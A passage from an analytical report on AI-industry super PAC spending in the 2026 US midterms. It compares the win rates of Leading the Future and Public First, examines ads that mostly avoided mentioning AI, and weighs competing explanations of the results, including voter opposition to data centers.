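| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future for Buckhout | Lost |
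| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First for Marques | Lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First for Ricketts | Won |
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First against Evans | Won |

Montana, which White still had as too close to call, adds a third loss for Leading the Future. That would leave it with no wins and three losses, while Public First would have two wins and one loss. Including Florida's 25th District, which is not on White's list, would give Leading the Future its only win and Public First a second loss. That one borderline race would lower Public First's win rate from 67% to 50%, so these records are too small to support a ranking.

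The same choice of races can also make a network's success rate look flattering. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) criticizes the crypto network Fairshake's claim that it backed winners in about 92% of its races. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, and about half of its $154.5 million went to losers. White calls this a "back the winners" strategy, in which small sums for near-certain winners reward friends of the industry and raise the success rate.

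Public First's reported record is 10 wins among 17 candidates, or 59%. This figure is harder to assess because it does not match the trackers' lists. Citation Needed listed 14 entries for the network on October 22, and adding Evans makes 15. It is also unclear whether a candidate like Marques, who won a primary and lost in November, counts as a win, a loss or both. The figure should carry little weight without the 17 names.

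Defending Our Values' win rate depends heavily on how it is measured. Results are complete for three of the candidates it supported, Marques, Singer and Ricketts. All three won their primaries, a rate of 100%, but only Ricketts won in November, a rate of 33%. Measured by money, the November rate is 13%, because the PAC spent $2.08 million on the three and only $262,625 of that on Ricketts.

Ricketts is also the candidate whose win the PAC can least claim to have influenced. It spent less on him than on anyone else it supported, and $250,765 of the money dates from February 10, nine months before the election. Fairshake later spent about $13.5 million against his opponent, roughly fifty times as much, but a count of wins credits both groups equally.

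If Defending Our Values changed any of its confirmed results, it more likely did so in Singer's race than in Nebraska. The PAC spent about $1.5 million in two weeks on this one House primary, attacking one Republican and promoting another, and its candidate became the nominee. The filings can't show whether he would have won without that spending. The race still counts as a loss in a tally of November winners.

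## What the advertisements and the press said

FEC filings describe an ad purchase in a few words, such as "media production," and don't record what viewers saw. The ads rarely explained what the two networks disagree about. Both networks promoted candidates with ads about Trump, immigration and healthcare, under committee names that didn't indicate a connection to AI.

### What voters saw

In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026), a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, examined more than 300 online video ad campaigns for and against midterm candidates. She took her examples from Google's public archive of political ads, searching from January 1 to October 23, 2026, and used FEC filings to trace the sponsors to the two networks.

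She found that the ads often did not mention AI, and that arms of the same network took opposite political sides. Think Big told Utah voters that they could trust Democrat Ben McAdams because he "fought back against MAGA." American Mission, part of the same network, ran the Texas ad calling Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior." Within one state, Public First's arm Defending Our Values ran a pro-Trump ad for Carlos De La Cruz, while its arm Jobs and Democracy ran one critical of Trump for Colin Allred. None of these four ads mentions AI.

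Google's archive leaves out broadcast television, mailings and text messages, which both networks also paid for. Reporting on those formats had similar findings. The Texas Tribune found that most ads by these PACs did not explicitly mention AI, and NBC News' *Ads funded by AI industry are flooding the 2026 election* found no reference to it in the networks' first ads in Texas and North Carolina.

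In Utah, Defending Our Values promoted Representative Celeste Maloy with the line "President Trump said it best, 'Celeste Maloy will never let you down,'" according to Wieder in *'I got crushed'*. But the group told Wieder it supported her because she had "worked the issue" of AI regulation. Her primary opponent, Phil Lyman, suspected that Chris Stewart, who held the seat before Maloy, wanted to keep some control over it. Lyman had an obvious motive to think so and offered no evidence beyond the connection.

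Defending Our Values' early ads for De La Cruz and Alexandra Mealer also left out AI. American Mission's ads came a little closer. Its ad for Gober mentioned technology investment in Texas to "defeat China," and its ad for Jessica Steinmann promised to "promote and advance American innovation." People who follow AI policy would recognize those phrases, but most viewers probably wouldn't connect them with AI regulation.

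Brad Carson told NBC News that "AI isn't the first thing on every voter's mind." Leading the Future had another reason not to mention AI, because polls showed that most voters were skeptical of it. Public First's position was more popular, but it also avoided the subject, possibly because voters disliked AI money whichever side it came from. In North Carolina, Public First spent more than $1.6 million promoting Representative Valerie Foushee as a progressive who stood up to Trump. Foushee won the primary, although her challenger, Nida Allam, attacked her for having an AI-linked group's support and the progressive group Justice Democrats ran an ad making the same complaint.

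The main exception was the campaign over Alex Bores in Manhattan. Jobs and Democracy told voters that he had seen "how dangerous unregulated AI could be" and wrote the RAISE Act in response. WYSU reported that an early ad against him warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation." Think Big also attacked Palantir's work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement, although Palantir's co-founder supported Leading the Future and Bores said he had left the company over that work.

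A later ad pointed out that Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted crypto fraudster, had funded a super PAC that supported Bores in 2022. It asked, "Is that really who should be shaping AI safety for our kids?" The network wanted lighter rules but was now presenting itself as the side concerned about safety, presumably because it thought Manhattan Democrats cared more about safety than about a patchwork of state laws.

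### What to call the two sides

Transformer sorts the groups on its tracker into "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety." The quotation marks are sensible because both terms are flattering and Leading the Future uses the first for itself. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told NBC News that the group looks for "the most pro-innovation candidates when it comes to AI."

Other outlets use less flattering terms. TIME's summary of Chow's article refers to "pro-acceleration groups," and Axios calls Leading the Future a "pro AI-industry" super PAC. Sataua in Fortune describes one industry "split into two camps." Sledge in The Intercept treats both networks as the AI lobby, and Campaign Legal Center counts OpenAI and Anthropic together as "Big AI."

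A third group of journalists describes the contest as OpenAI against Anthropic. NPR called the Bores race part of a "proxy war" and disclosed that Anthropic is one of NPR's financial supporters. Wieder notes, however, that both companies say they are independent of the political groups. This framing also understates the role of Andreessen Horowitz, the largest donor to Leading the Future, which has its own reasons to want light rules for all the AI companies it invests in.

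Josh Vlasto denies that Leading the Future opposes state laws. In CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), he said the group supports New York's RAISE Act. It does so because Governor Kathy Hochul had the bill's reporting requirements and penalties weakened before it became law. The group still opposed Bores, largely because he had pushed for the stricter version.

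Carson does not present Public First as an opponent of AI or national rules. He told CNBC that advanced models have "a lot of benefits" as well as dangers, and that preemption would be natural under a "comprehensive federal approach." CNBC called the two groups' differences "far more nuanced" than being for or against regulation, and noted that both want to protect children online.

According to Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, more than 80 influencers on X were probably paid to share articles favorable to the AI industry. Some of the articles attacked "doomers," a harsher label for people worried about AI. One of the posts was marked as an ad and mentioned Build American AI, Leading the Future's nonprofit. This links the nonprofit to that post but does not show that it paid for the others.

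### Was it safety against acceleration?

People often describe the election as a contest between those who want AI made safe and accelerationists, who want it built as fast as possible. Much supports this description. The networks want different things from Congress, Carson and Stewart founded Public First specifically to oppose Leading the Future, and the networks' leaders criticize each other in interviews. The Bores race also fits, but imperfectly, because Micah Lasher, who beat Bores, had co-sponsored the same AI law without attracting similar attacks. Leading the Future seems to have cared more about defeating the law's most prominent advocate than about punishing everyone who supported it.

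Critics object that AI companies or their investors paid for both sides, so the fight may have been about which firms get the rules they prefer. But corporate rivalry does not explain some of the individual donors. Wieder reported that the two largest backers of Dream NYC, a separate super PAC that spent more than $1.7 million supporting Bores, were an Anthropic employee and an OpenAI employee who both work on AI safety. The OpenAI employee was paying to elect a candidate whom OpenAI's president was helping to defeat. Carson says Public First Action also has donors who work at OpenAI and Google, but the nonprofit doesn't publish a list that would confirm this. These donations don't rule out self-interest on Anthropic's part, since a company can sincerely want rules that also benefit it.

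Hardly any of the ads were about safety or acceleration, which is another problem for the view that the elections were a contest between the two. The best answer is that a super PAC writes ads to win votes, so its choice of candidates is a better guide to its aims. Leading the Future used a questionnaire and reviewed candidates' public records, according to Hunt. Groups concerned with Israel, crypto and the environment have also long campaigned on unrelated subjects. This is a convincing account of what the donors wanted. But voters outside Manhattan were mostly not asked to choose between the two positions on AI, so the results are poor evidence of which one they prefer.

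The networks also seldom opposed each other in the same race. They could still have competed over who sits in Congress by helping elect different kinds of people in different districts. Brian Roberts, a professor of government at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune that the strategy is "to elect kindred spirits."

That answer works only if the two sides' candidates disagree about AI, which is doubtful for the candidates Defending Our Values supported. Mealer told The Texas Tribune that she wanted "clear, uniform regulations across the country" and would help write Trump's AI framework into law. The framework recommends that Congress override state laws that "impose undue burdens," which is closer to Leading the Future's position than to Public First's. De La Cruz fits the answer better, since he calls on his website for stronger export controls on chips and tighter security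 at AI labs. Allred, the Texas Democrat, wants a federal framework that leaves state laws in place. "Pro-safety" is a fair description of Public First's own priorities and of Democrats like Bores and Allred, but it is much less informative about the Republicans whom Defending Our Values supported.

### How each side explained the result

Stan reported that Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts," though the network's own Republicans had also done badly in close races. Bloomberg's headline likewise described gains for AI safety advocates. WIRED reported that the biggest pro-AI network had little effect on the midterms.

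These accounts are compatible, because Leading the Future could have failed without Public First being the cause. Stan, citing WIRED's figures, reports that Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million unspent. It stayed out of most close races, so their results were not much of a defeat for it. If Public First meant that preemption is now less likely to pass, the new Congress will be a better test of that than the election results.

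Leading the Future was quieter about its biggest fight. After Bores lost in June, a critic of the network pointed out in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that it had not celebrated, and said, "I think they know they were not responsible for it." Another possible explanation is that celebrating would have drawn more attention to unpopular money. The network's strongest defense is probably its record in primaries, though this has the same weakness as Fairshake's high success rate. By CNBC's count, 25 of the 28 candidates it backed had won by early July.

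In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively* (Charles, 2026) reported the remark on October 5, four weeks before the general election, so Altman can only have been judging the primaries and the public reaction to them. The remark is notable because OpenAI's president was one of the largest donors. It was also convenient, as it put some distance between OpenAI and a super PAC that had upset the company's own staff.

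Some journalists thought the whole industry had lost. Calder McHugh of Politico discussed the results on WNYC radio in *How Big Tech Lost the Midterms*, which has the same title as a Politico Magazine article. Koebler (2026), in *‘There Is One Fight’*, called the election a "wholesale rejection of Silicon Valley's worldview." If that is right, it is hard to consider a network backed by Anthropic's money the winner, whatever Public First said about the result.

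### Anger at data centers

TIME's explanation depends less on either network. Chow wrote that voter anger over AI data centers helped Democrats win, while the well-funded groups on the other side struggled to turn their money into victories.

The best evidence for this comes from ballot measures. Voters went against data centers in 40 of 41 measures, according to *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). The measures covered more than 30 localities in nine states. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter, and Perry, Ohio, put limits on large operators that want tax breaks. These votes didn't involve candidates, so dislike of a particular Republican can't explain them. The measures are not a national sample, however, because they tend to appear where a project has already upset people.

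People can also oppose a data center without supporting Public First's program. They may object to the noise, water use or electricity bills and have no view on testing models before release or controlling chip exports. The ballot measures were bad news for the AI industry, but they don't show that voters wanted the safety side's policies.

Democratic candidates thought the issue would help them. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with paid ads about tech accountability, worth about $60 million by some estimates. It found only two ads from 2020 to 2024 in which Democrats or their allies mentioned Big Tech. The group argues that campaigns test a message carefully before spending heavily on it. The spending is reasonable evidence of what the campaigns expected to work, but the group favors such messages and published its analysis before the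 votes were counted. In two of its examples, Laurie Buckhout lost in North Carolina after an ad attacked her for having an AI super PAC's support, while Pete Ricketts won in Nebraska despite an ad about tax breaks for Meta.

In Buckhout's case, it is hard to separate the effect of the spending from the effect of the anger, because AI money paid for ads that supported her and also gave her opponents something to attack. Likewise, in South Carolina, Annie Andrews called Darline Graham "Data Center Darline" while Leading the Future's arms were spending millions to support Graham. The ads may have won Graham some votes and the nickname may have lost her others, but the final margin shows only the combined result.

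Public anger may also have determined where the networks spent. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout." Observers who spoke to Sledge thought this was why the super PACs avoided contested races in the fall. If so, the anger both reduced the spending and made it less effective, and a simple comparison of money and results would not separate the two effects. A better test would compare similar Republicans in similar districts, with and without AI money, but the super PACs spent so little in contested general elections that there are very few such races to compare.
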